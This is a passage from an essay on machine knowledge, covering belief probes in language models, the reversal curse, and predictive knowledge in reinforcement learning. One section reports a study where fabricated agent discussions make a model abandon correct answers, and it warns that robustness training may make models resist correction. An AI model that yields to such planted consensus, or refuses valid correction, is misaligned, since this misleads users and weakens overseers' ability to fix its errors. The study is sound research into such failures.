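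Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turned this idea into a general account of what people know. They argue that to explain someone's behaviour, we need to know both what information she has and under what conditions she can access it. A soldier who walks an intricate path through a minefield has information about where the mines are, but he may not be able to draw the path on paper. The published version represents a state of mind by an "access table", which pairs each purpose with the information available for it.

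Many people are stuck when asked to name an English word that ends in "mt", but when asked whether "dreamt" is such a word, they say yes at once. The table for these people has the information in the row for checking a suggested word, while the row for finding one is blank. Whether they knew the answer before they heard it therefore has no single answer. Elga and Rayo (2021) later built a theory of decision on this basis in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Standard decision theory gives a person one set of degrees of confidence for all her choices, whereas theirs gives her a separate set for each kind of choice, so she can be sure of something when she makes one decision and unsure of it when she makes another.

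Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that talk of fragments makes theories of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory. The objection has some force against the access table. Saying that a person can't find "dreamt" because the information is missing from one row only repeats that she can't find it. An explanation would have to describe how her memory searches for words, and why it does so more easily from a whole word than from its last letters. A person may also miss a conclusion because she has every premise in mind but hasn't worked out what follows. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* separates such limits on how people process the representations they have from the division of beliefs into fragments. Still, the table is a useful record of which questions a person or a machine can answer, whatever explains the pattern.

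"Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools" (1985) provides well-known evidence that knowledge can depend on its setting. Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold food on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers first posed as customers and asked what purchases would cost and how much change they should get. The children answered about 98% of the 63 questions correctly. Later, the researchers gave the same children pencil, paper and problems based on the sums they had already done. The children solved about 74% of the word problems and 37% of those set out as bare arithmetic.

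A 12-year-old coconut seller was typical. When a customer wanted four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, he started from the price of three, 105, and added 35 in steps to reach 140. When he later had to work out 35 × 4 on paper, he multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20, carried the 2, added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of after, and wrote 200.

Five children are a small sample, and the sessions differed in more than one way. But the written test came second, so any benefit from practice should have raised its scores. The children also used different methods in the two settings. At the stall they broke quantities into convenient groups and kept track of what the numbers stood for, while on paper they tried to follow a school procedure they had only half learned. The seller's difficulty was therefore partly a lack of knowledge, since he didn't know how to do written multiplication. But he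 had a method that would have given the right answer, and the way the researchers posed the problem led him not to use it.

If knowledge had to be free of all such limits, the seller wouldn't know the price of four coconuts. That is hard to accept, because he can tell anyone who asks. So either beliefs don't have to combine freely, or people have far fewer of them than we suppose.

### Which range of tasks should count

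A defender of the argument can reply that usability comes in degrees. The seller can use the same arithmetic with any customer, for different numbers of coconuts and to make change, whereas the rat can use its information about the food for only one response. Both are limited, but the seller is much closer to the man who believes the food is poisonous. On this view, information does not become knowledge at an exact point, and the more widely a system can use a fact, the stronger the case that it knows that fact.

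The number of tasks can't be the whole measure, because people can divide tasks as finely as they like. Deliveries to four rooms can count as one task or four. A speaker also uses the rules of her grammar to talk, to follow what others say and to judge new sentences, so Stich's leading example of isolated information already serves several tasks. But it can't be combined with other information to serve different goals. The man's belief about poison, by contrast, can lead him to feed someone or to stop them from eating, depending on what he wants.

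Requiring success at every conceivable task would be too strict, since agents often fail for reasons other than missing information. The delivery robot with a list of doors can't tell anyone that C and D are connected, but that is because it can't speak, not a reason to doubt that it has the information. A fairer test would use tasks where the fact affects success and the agent already has the other skills it needs. For the door between C and D, these would include deliveries in both directions, detours when another door is shut, and deliveries that should avoid the door because someone is painting it. The Brazilian seller's failure at written multiplication would be weaker evidence of missing knowledge than a failure to price four coconuts for a customer who asked in an unfamiliar way.

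The number of uses to test should depend on the claim someone wants to make. An engineer who says a robot knows its delivery route needs to test fewer uses than one who says it knows the building.

### Standards for belief in language models

Language models can attempt so many kinds of task that whether their information is usable across tasks becomes a practical question. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a model works like a belief. They focused on the model's internals because they thought its behaviour offered too little evidence. For instance, an experimenter can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, but a language model has no use for the winnings. They also pointed out that the models didn't plan far ahead, which was a fair description of the chatbots they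 had in mind but fits today's software agents less well.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple function that researchers train to detect a property from a network's internal activity. Here the probe receives the activity that a sentence produces and classifies whether the model takes the sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein's first standard is that the readings should mostly be accurate for claims that the model can be expected to get right, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Their earlier work shows why accuracy isn't enough. Other researchers had trained probes that did well on simple statements, but when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in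 the new ones.

Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup, and disbelieve that the cup is not to the right of the dog. Researchers can apply this standard even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd. Coherence alone is also too weak, because other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, can produce a pattern nearly as consistent as truth.

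Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's beliefs work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. There is some evidence that models don't meet this standard. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the internal direction separating true from false statements can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the standard is partly for researchers' benefit, since a model could keep track of truth in several ways that are hard to read. A model's failure to meet it is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge.

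The fourth standard, use, comes closest to Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction. A model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can check this by changing the representation and watching the output. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers alter its internal activity so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper. Without such a check, a probe may find information that interests researchers but that the model doesn't use.

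All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a comprehensive test of use across many tasks. This gap matters because a representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform, yet affect only what the model writes when someone asks "true or false?"

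Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, drew on the theory of knowledge to compare five definitions of knowledge. They asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with a short statement of each definition.

| A system knows a claim if... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| it is true and the system believes it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
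| it is true, and the system believes it and is justified | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| it simply knows it, with no further analysis in terms of belief | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| it reached the claim through intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| it believes the claim, and this helps it make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

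The predictive definition, which Fierro and colleagues base on J. L. Austin's work, comes closest to the idea that knowledge must be usable. It was unpopular among philosophers, perhaps partly because the survey described such beliefs as "useful", which some respondents may have taken to mean that all knowledge must serve someone's practical aims.

The two groups also disagreed about existing models. Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things and 54% said that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, a difference of about one person in a group of about 38. More people in both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, said that such models could know things in theory.

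Fierro and colleagues show how much the definition matters by asking a small version of Meta's Llama 3 about the platypus. It answered correctly that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it also said that mammals do not lay eggs. Their full true-belief definition, which the survey left out for brevity, requires a system to believe everything that follows from a claim and nothing that conflicts with it. By this standard, Llama 3 did not know that platypuses are mammals. By the predictive definition, which covers only relevant consequences and allows some errors, it did know this, because its statement that mammals do not lay eggs is true of most mammals.

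The strict verdict seems wrong. Many people who know what a platypus is would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they usually don't. People also don't believe everything that follows from what they know. For example, someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing every theorem. The predictive definition is more realistic, though it leaves researchers to decide which consequences are relevant.

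### Facts learned in one direction

Language models can sometimes use a piece of information in one task but not in another. In 2023, Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-3 and other models on statements about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-3 learned some of these facts with the description first and the name second. It could then produce the right name from the description about 97% of the time, but almost never the description from the name. For facts learned with the name first, giving GPT-3 the description did not even make the correct name more probable than a random one. The researchers called this failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B" the "reversal curse".

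GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Tom Cruise as her son. Yet if a prompt contains "A is B", models can easily answer questions about B.

The models therefore had the skill of reversing a statement, and their correct answers in the original direction show that they had stored some information about the fact. In Elga and Rayo's terms, one row of the access table was full and another was blank. Training had made the model likely to produce B after A, but nothing had made it likely to produce A after B, so it would be misleading to imagine that the network contained the complete fact and just couldn't reach it. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the model could go through famous actors and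 recall each one's mother, much as a person may have to recite part of the alphabet to find the letter before Q.

The original percentages come from models that are now old, and researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem, including training on text in reversed order. A similar asymmetry appeared in a later, much larger collection of answers. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every person, place or organisation it had named, and so on until they had 101 million statements. These included 318,000 claims that one person was married to another, but only 8,000 had a matching claim about the second person. Of 61,000 statements that named a company's parent, 6,000 had a matching statement that named the subsidiary.

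These figures are weaker evidence that the model couldn't retrieve what it had stored. It gave an average of 35 statements about each subject, so it may have left out a marriage it would have confirmed if asked. When Hu and colleagues repeated the request about Bush 100 times, some lists had about 21 items and others about 38. The model also invented some spouses, and in those cases it had no knowledge to reverse.

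Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) connected the reversal curse with Tolman's rats, which learned a maze before they had any use for it. In "Latent Learning", they argue that neural networks are poor at learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful in a later one. In one experiment, they trained agents to find particular objects in simulated mazes. On the way, the agents passed other objects that had never been their goal in that maze. When the researchers later made one of these objects the goal, the agents did poorly, although they had seen where it was.

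The agents did better when Lampinen and colleagues retrieved a relevant earlier episode and placed it in the network's current input. The researchers compare this to how people recall a particular event and use it for a new purpose. They also found that networks need practice using information from their current input before retrieval helps much.

Here the evidence suggests that the agents lacked the knowledge. Their experience had included the object's location, but the researchers chose the right episode themselves and supplied the location again from a saved record. The agents' success shows that they could use the information once they had it, but not whether they had kept any of it. In the reversal experiments, by contrast, the model's correct answers in one direction came from its own training. If we count the saved episodes as part of the agent's memory, just as the delivery robot's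 list is part of the robot, then an agent that could search them and find the right one by itself would have knowledge that its network alone lacks.

### Correct answers that change under pressure

Knowledge can also seem to disappear when other information competes with it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then placed before each question a made-up discussion in which several other AI agents confidently gave the same wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, it had consistently named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis when the agents in the discussion named him.

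Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which answers would survive. For each of 2,000 facts, they prepared an average of about eight questions on related matters, such as other facts about the same person. Their measure of "neighbour consistency" multiplies the model's success rate on the main question by its typical success rate on the related ones:

S = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for the *m* related questions. The exponent keeps the score from shrinking simply because there are more related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers four related ones correctly 100%, 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is about 0.77. If it always gets one of the related questions wrong, its score is zero.

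They took facts that the model always got right and compared those with high and low scores on this measure. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3-30B lost about 29% of its accuracy on the lowest-scoring 35% of the facts and 18% on the highest-scoring 35%. The three other models showed the same pattern. This supports the idea that a system is less likely to abandon a fact when it can connect it with others. Someone who knows a lot about Viana's career, rather than just his name, has reasons to doubt a claim that Palis held his post.

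But the link may partly reflect familiarity. The high-scoring facts were also easier and better known, with a median popularity of about 7 on a ten-point scale, against 4 for the others. A model may have seen a famous fact so often that it keeps its answer when contradicted, and may also know related facts, without either causing the other. The size of the original collapse is also uncertain, because in the main experiments the same model still answered 62% of the low-scoring questions and 81% of the high-scoring ones correctly when all the other agents were wrong, far more than 33.8%.

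The model had just given the right answers 30 times in a row, so the changed answers don't show that it lacked the knowledge. The knowledge may not have been out of reach either. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B to reconsider, its loss on the low-scoring facts fell from 29% to 16%, so it could often recover the answer without being given it. The model may have had the information but given more weight to what the others said. People do this too, sometimes with good reason. A person who remembers an obscure vice-president's name, but hears several colleagues agree on another, has reason to think she is mistaken.

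Xu and colleagues also taught a model 100 facts that it had previously got wrong. One method trained it on many rewordings of each fact, and another also trained it to keep the same answer when unrelated or loosely related text came before the question. The two versions answered 92.4% and 93.0% of plain questions correctly, but under pressure the first averaged 31% and the second 61%. The second could therefore use what it had learned in far more situations, a difference that plain questions alone would not have revealed. The researchers warn that the same training could make a model keep a false answer when someone tries to correct it, so an answer that never changes is not a sure sign of knowledge.

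## Knowledge as prediction of experience

An agent that must check its own information can only compare it with what it observes. Some researchers in reinforcement learning have concluded that all of an agent's knowledge should consist of predictions about what it will observe if it behaves in certain ways. On this view, the second delivery robot knows that a door joins C and D if it correctly predicts what its sensors will register when it drives through that door.

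### The predictive knowledge hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, has long argued that "to know is to predict experience", as he puts it in undated lecture slides. Sutton (2001) began with a practical problem: people must check everything an AI system knows unless the system can check it itself. He pointed out that it is easy to write "there is a book on the table" but very hard to spell out even a small part of what would verify it, such as the sights and feelings involved in picking the book up.

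Ring (2021) gives the strongest version of this view in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, which he had mostly written by 2013. His "predictive knowledge hypothesis" is that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own stream of sensations and actions. For example, he takes "my keys are in my pocket" to mean that if he puts his hand in his pocket, he will probably feel his keys. This prediction can be correct even if he never reaches for them.

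Ring contrasts such knowledge with Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand. Cyc's website asked visitors to confirm, for example, that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. Hardly anyone has weighed canes and pillows or read about their weights, but people can answer by imagining lifting them. Ring concludes that Cyc lacked experience of the world, and that adding more statements about pillows would not have supplied it.

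### Value functions and their generalisations

To make the hypothesis precise, its defenders start from the value function, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it follows a certain policy. Later rewards usually count for less. If the discount γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. The value of a state *s* is

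V(*s*) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀ is the reward for being in *s*, R₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent starts in *s* and follows the policy. Many authors start the sum at the next step, which changes the numbers but not the argument. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers use value functions to rank policies. One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state.

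The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, leaves out rewards and predicts where the agent will be. For a starting state *s* and any state *s*′, it is

M(*s*, *s*′) = E[I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …]

where I at each step is 1 if the agent is in *s*′ and 0 if it is anywhere else. An agent that also knows the reward in each state can calculate V(*s*) by multiplying each successor value by the reward in that state and adding up the results.

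Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, replaced reward with any signal the agent can measure. A general value function has the form

G(*s*) = E[C₀ + γ₁C₁ + γ₁γ₂C₂ + …]

where C is the chosen signal, or "cumulant", and the discount can now differ from state to state. A discount of zero ends the count. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to predict how many steps it will take to reach a wall if it keeps driving forward. She sets the signal to 1 at every step and the discount to 1 until the robot reaches the wall, where the discount becomes 0. If the wall is five steps away, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Sutton and colleagues also allow a final amount when the count ends, such as 1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it.

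An ordinary value function is a general value function whose signal is the reward. Each entry in a successor representation is also a general value function, with a signal that is 1 in a single state and 0 in all others.

### What carries over when the task changes

Suppose a delivery robot follows a fixed policy of driving from A to B, then to C, where it stays. Each move takes one step and the discount factor is 0.5. When the robot starts from A, the successor value of A is 1 because the robot is already there, and the value of B is 0.5 because the robot is there one step later. The robot is in C from the second step on, so the value of C is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + ..., which sums to 0.5.

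If each step in C brings a reward of 1 and the other rooms bring nothing, A is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The values of all three rooms in this case and three others are:

| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 in C | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward of 1 in B instead | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of 2 in B instead | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward of 1 in C, but the way from B to C is closed | 0 | 0 | 2 |

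When the reward moves from C to B, the values of A and B happen to stay the same, but the old value function still ranks C highest, although C's value is now 0. If the reward in B is 2, all three old values are wrong. The robot can't correct them from the values alone, because it can't tell which rooms contributed to A's value of 0.5. The successor values are still correct, so the robot only has to multiply them by the new rewards and add the results. For A, this gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.

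This calculation gives the value of the old policy, which may no longer be the best. A robot that stopped in B would collect 2 at every step from then on, so A would be worth 2. To find this out, the robot would need predictions about stopping in B as well as driving on to C.

Closing the way from B to C makes the successor values wrong. If the robot now stays in B, its successor values from A become 1, 1 and 0, but the old ones still predict visits to C. One closed door can alter many successor values because they combine the effects of the doors with the effects of the policy. The second delivery robot only has to remove one door from its list. This ease of updating is the main advantage of a model of how actions change states.

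*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent that learned to play Crafter, a simple survival game, by a method that builds no explicit model of the game. The researchers changed only one thing in an observed state and recorded how the agent's value predictions changed. For instance, the tools and raw materials the agent was carrying strongly affected its predictions, apparently as a measure of how far the game had progressed. The researchers conclude that after long training, the value function forms a world model, in the sense that it has absorbed how the environment works.

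The test shows that the predictions depend on particular features of the game, but a value function can reflect a lot about an environment and still store it in a form that serves only one task. A similar test on the delivery robot would show that the value of A depends on being able to get from B to C, yet the robot couldn't use that value to work out what A is worth when the reward moves.

### Predictions that a robot learned

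General value functions avoid this limit if an agent learns enough of them. Sutton and colleagues gave each prediction its own small learning program, called a "demon", and ran the demons in parallel on a mobile robot, the Critterbot. In one test, a demon learned to predict how many steps the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it drove forward. In another, a demon predicted how long the spinning robot would take to stop. The researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor, and the prediction adapted each time.

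The stopping demon received only the speed of one wheel, so it could not tell the surfaces apart before the robot started to brake. It learned how long stopping took on the current floor and had to relearn this whenever the floor changed, so an engineer would say that it knew the stopping time but nothing about floors.

The demons could also learn about one way of behaving while the robot behaved in another, which researchers call off-policy learning. A robot that turns at random will sometimes turn left for a few steps, and those steps are evidence about what would happen if it always turned left. After 100,000 steps of random spinning, eight demons had each learned a nearly optimal way to maximise a different sensor's reading. Sutton and colleagues also recorded about eight and a half hours of random driving and trained a demon to seek a bright light. When they put the robot in the middle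 of its pen, facing away from the light, it typically turned at once and drove towards it.

The robot drove randomly, with no goal, but gathered information it could later use to reach one. Tolman's rats similarly learned the maze before there was food in it. In the robot's case, however, the researchers chose the goal and trained the demon on the recordings before testing it.

In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) reported that a robot had learned thousands of predictions accurately in real time, though all of them concerned a single way of behaving. Having many predictions does not make them useful, and Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on how an agent could represent and learn such knowledge and had only suggested how the agent could use it.

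### From touch to floor plans

Knowing that a building has four rooms is far removed from sensor readings. Ring tries to connect the two in a thought experiment about a robot with a camera, wheels and a finger that registers touch. He builds up the robot's knowledge in twelve layers, with each new prediction based on earlier ones.

The robot first predicts whether it would feel something if it extended its finger. It then predicts what that prediction would be if it turned 30 degrees to the left or right. Repeating this step gives twelve predictions, arranged like the numbers on a clock, of whether the robot could touch something if it turned in each direction. Next, it predicts how many steps forward it can roll in each of the twelve directions before something is within reach.

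To a robot, a wall is something that stays within reach at its side as it rolls along. In a room, the robot predicts that it would soon reach a wall if it went forward, backward, left or right. In a doorway, it predicts something close on both sides and a room a short way ahead. It could tell a kitchen from a living room by predicting which room each door would lead to.

Ring also considers an obstacle that disappears while the camera points elsewhere. As the robot turns, it keeps updating its predictions as though the obstacle were still there, and corrects them once the camera shows that the obstacle is gone. The predictions therefore work as a kind of memory for things out of sight, and the robot can discover that one of them is false.

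Ring's thought experiment is good evidence that predictions about touch can express facts about rooms. It doesn't show that a real robot would learn them, because Ring assumes a perfect learning program with as much experience as it needs, and he chooses every prediction by hand. He adds that it is unknown whether such predictions can capture everything an agent needs to know.

Later researchers have tried to let agents choose their own predictions. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes methods for an agent to generate and refine extra predictions that help it represent information relevant to its main objective. These methods select predictions for their value to one task, so they may discard information that would be useful for a different task.

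### When the worse prediction has the lower error

An agent that chooses its own predictions needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Sutton and colleagues consider a learned prediction true to the extent that its numbers match the actual values. In practice, an agent compares its predictions with the signals it later receives. Kearney and colleagues argue that this comparison can favour the wrong prediction, which is one of their main reasons for evaluating knowledge separately from task performance.

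Kearney and colleagues' simplest example is a square pulse, a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back to 0. The task is to predict the discounted sum of the signal's future values, with a discount of 0.3. A good prediction should rise just before the pulse begins and fall just before it ends. They compare an estimator that does this with one that repeats the signal's previous value. The repeating estimator always reacts too late, but it has the lower total error.

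An estimator can have a lower total error and still be less useful to the agent. Suppose the signal switches on once and off once in 100 steps, and we scale the correct prediction to run from 0 to 1. An estimator that repeats the signal is wrong for a few steps around each switch and almost exactly right otherwise, so its errors add up to about 5. An estimator that anticipates both switches but is always off by 0.1 has a total error of 10. If the signal represents a collision, only the second estimator gives the agent time to brake.

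Kearney and colleagues then ran an experiment in the video game Minecraft. The agent moved around a pen of 30 by 30 blocks, where each wall had a different colour at its base. At each step it received 100 randomly chosen pixels from the camera image and a signal for whether it was touching something. It had to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out.

One version of the agent based this prediction on a detailed encoding of its observations. The other had a single input that was always 1, so its prediction was one adjustable number that couldn't depend on what the camera showed. This second version predicted a wall only while the agent was already touching one. Both versions then learned two more predictions: whether there would be something to touch after turning left, and whether there would be after turning right. These used the full observations but took the first prediction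 as their target, much as in Ring's layers.

The researchers ran 30 trials of 250,000 steps and scored the predictions with RUPEE, a measure an agent can calculate as it learns. By this measure, the version with the single constant input predicted touch better than the other version. Its left and right predictions scored only slightly worse, but comparing them with the actual wall positions showed that they were badly wrong. When the agent approached a wall and turned left, the wall was on its right. This version predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and one on the left even as the agent turned away.

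RUPEE tracks how close a prediction is to the best that its inputs allow, not how accurate it is. An estimator with one constant input has very little to learn, which may be why it scores well. The Minecraft result is therefore mainly a reason for caution about measures an agent can calculate for itself. Comparing the predictions with the real walls exposed the bad ones at once, but this was possible only because the researchers had built the pen. In the pulse example, even a direct comparison with later signals favours the less useful estimator.

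### Looking at how a prediction was learned

Kearney and colleagues propose examining the learning process as well as a prediction's error. Each input has a weight that sets how much it affects the prediction. Their learning method also gives each weight a step size that sets how far a new observation can change it. Step sizes grow when successive corrections point in the same direction and shrink when they don't. An input with a large weight and a small step size is probably relevant to the prediction, since the agent relies on it and has stopped revising its weight.

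Step sizes alone distinguished the good left and right predictions from the bad ones, because they fell for the good ones as the agent learned but stayed at about 0.25 for the bad ones. They didn't distinguish the two original touch predictions. Dividing the size of each weight by its step size separated the good predictions from the bad at both levels.

This result is promising, but the test was easy because one of the touch predictions had no useful input and the researchers knew in advance which one it was. The measure also can't show why an input is relevant. An agent in this pen could learn to recognise walls by the four colours at their bases, and its weights might be large and stable. If someone then repainted the pen, the agent's predictions could fail without any earlier warning from the measure. Looking inside the learner helps to detect predictions that have no useful input, but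 it may miss those that are right by coincidence, like the robot's list of doors copied from signs that happened to be correct.

### What makes a prediction true and justified

For predictions to count as knowledge in the classical sense, something must justify them. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) sets aside the question of belief and argues that reliable accuracy is not enough, for reasons that recall Henry and the barn façades. Henry's method of spotting barns is reliable in most places but unreliable in the county with the façades. Similarly, an agent's predictions can be accurate in one set of states and inaccurate in another, and nothing in the world determines which set should be used to judge their reliability.

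Recordings of a person controlling a robotic arm illustrate the problem with judging knowledge by accuracy alone. Two predictions estimated the elbow's angle roughly 2.5 seconds ahead. One anticipated the elbow's movements and the other only followed them, but the one that followed had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. By that standard, the prediction that never anticipates anything would be the better candidate for knowledge.

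A defender of reliability could reply that the researchers measured the wrong thing. If the prediction is meant to prepare the arm for movement, errors just before a movement should count for more, and the anticipating prediction could then score better. That seems right, but it makes the assessment depend on a purpose. The same prediction could count as knowledge for one task and not for another, although general value functions were supposed to represent facts about the world independently of any particular task. Perhaps the best compromise is that a prediction's truth depends only on the world, while which errors matter depends on what the agent is going to do.

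A red wall doesn't look red under green light or through a faulty camera, which is a problem for Ring's claim that a red wall is one we would perceive as red if we looked at it. We could require normal light and a normal camera, but these conditions are further facts about the world, which also need translating into predictions. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised this objection in 1948 against C. I. Lewis, who had analysed statements about objects in a similar way. Chisholm argued that no statement about what someone will experience follows from a statement about an object alone.

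Ring expects the translation to end eventually in raw experience without becoming circular. His robot handles this better than a one-line translation would suggest, because it links its predictions in a network. If its touch sensor got stuck at 1, the robot would correctly predict a touch signal in the middle of an empty room, but it would also find that it could roll through the supposed wall. It could then learn to trust the sensor less. This shows how an agent can use other predictions to correct a mistake about an object, but not that the fact about the wall is nothing more than those predictions.

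### General claims

Knowledge also includes general claims and the ability to recognise the same thing again. Kearney and Oxton (2019) argue in *Making Meaning* that general value functions alone can't provide this kind of knowledge. They draw on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished between raw sensations, the relations we perceive between them, and the general ideas we apply to particular cases. A hiker who sees smoke may expect fire, but she needs more than that association to conclude that the smoke comes from a campfire rather than a forest fire.

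In this account, a general value function links the sight of smoke to a prediction of fire. It averages over everything the agent has experienced in a given state, so it keeps no record of individual experiences. An agent can use it to predict that it is about to bump into a wall, but not to tell that it hit the same wall ten and a hundred steps ago.

A defender of the predictive view can use predictions alone to distinguish returning to a room from entering another one like it. Suppose the four rooms in the ring look identical and someone has removed the signs. A robot that leaves A and passes through four doors in the same direction is back in A, but it can't tell this from what it sees. It could still predict that if it leaves a parcel in a room, it will find the parcel again after going through four doors, but not after three. Ring could add that the difference consists of nothing more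 than such predictions. He cites William James, who held that a useful distinction must have practical consequences.

But the robot would need to connect the parcel it left with the one it found later, and to know that the same prediction holds for every room. Separate predictions for each starting room would be correct but wouldn't express what they have in common. Kearney and Oxton suggest combining many predictions into a model that relates states by the actions that lead from one to another. They regard predictions as a good foundation for general knowledge, but criticize the claim that knowledge contains nothing else.

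A related objection is that Ring's hierarchy is unnecessary because it could be flattened into a single model that predicts the next observation. Ring answers that the hierarchy is meant to provide a scaffold for learning further knowledge. That is a good reason to build it in layers. But if a flat model could make all the same predictions, an agent with either model would know the same facts by Ring's own standard, and the models would differ only in how they help the agent learn.

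### The distant past and things nobody can observe

Facts about the past are harder to turn into predictions. Ring suggests only that it is "not inconceivable" that the same principles could eventually cover historical facts, mathematics and ancient Rome. The usual approach is to translate a statement about the past into predictions about evidence. A. J. Ayer did this in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), treating statements about the past as rules for predicting the experiences people normally say verify them. On this view, knowing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon would mean predicting what one would find in ancient texts.

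Treating a claim about the past as a prediction of future observations confuses an event with the evidence for it. Suppose the door between B and C was shut for a minute last Tuesday, the robot recorded this, and no other trace remains. The record is true because of what happened on Tuesday. If the record is lost, no future observation depends on whether the door was shut, yet it was still either shut or open. A defender can say that anyone who had driven up to the door during that minute would have hit it. That preserves the link with experience, but nobody can run that test now, and Sutton originally preferred predictions because an agent could check them.

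A designer could accept this loss and still use the proposal as engineering advice. Information that makes no difference to anything an agent could observe is unlikely to help it act, so the designer may reasonably leave it out. This claim is weaker than Ring's hypothesis because it concerns which knowledge is worth giving a machine, not what knowledge is.

Unobservable causes raise a similar question. Sutton and colleagues mention that computer servers in the next room could affect the Critterbot's magnetic sensor. A demon could learn to predict the readings without representing servers or magnetic fields. An engineer who knows the cause can also say that the readings will change if the company moves the servers upstairs. A defender of the predictive view can answer that the engineer has more predictions, including conditional ones about what would happen if someone moved the servers. A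 robot that could switch the servers on and off might learn some of these conditional predictions too.

Two theories might agree on every possible observation and still disagree about what exists. Ring's hypothesis implies that there is nothing more to know in that case, while philosophers who believe that science describes a hidden reality would say that at most one of the theories is true. Real agents are far from this case because they make only a small fraction of the possible predictions. An agent can predict its magnetic readings perfectly without being able to predict what will happen when the servers move, just as a system can predict orbits without having learned the mechanics behind them.

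## World models and what competence at many tasks requires

An agent that could predict the result of every action in every state could work out most other predictions from those. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the term "world model" for an estimate of the probability of each state that might follow a given state and action. The second delivery robot's list of doors is a simple example in which every probability is 0 or 1.

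Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Some researchers use the term for a network's internal representation of the current state, whether or not the network can predict what actions do.

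*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) observes that a system's world model is easy to locate when engineers give the system a separate module for predicting the effects of actions. It is harder to tell whether an agent without such a module has learned a world model. The first delivery robot succeeds without one, so success at a single task does not show that an agent has a world model. Several theorems concern how much more an agent must be able to do before its success guarantees that it has one.

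### Models fitted to one task

Even an agent with a built-in model may have one that fits only its own task. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. An agent that plans with a model uses it to update its estimates of how good each state is. For a given policy and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the updated number for state *s* is

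T[*v*](*s*) = E[R + γ*v*(S′)]

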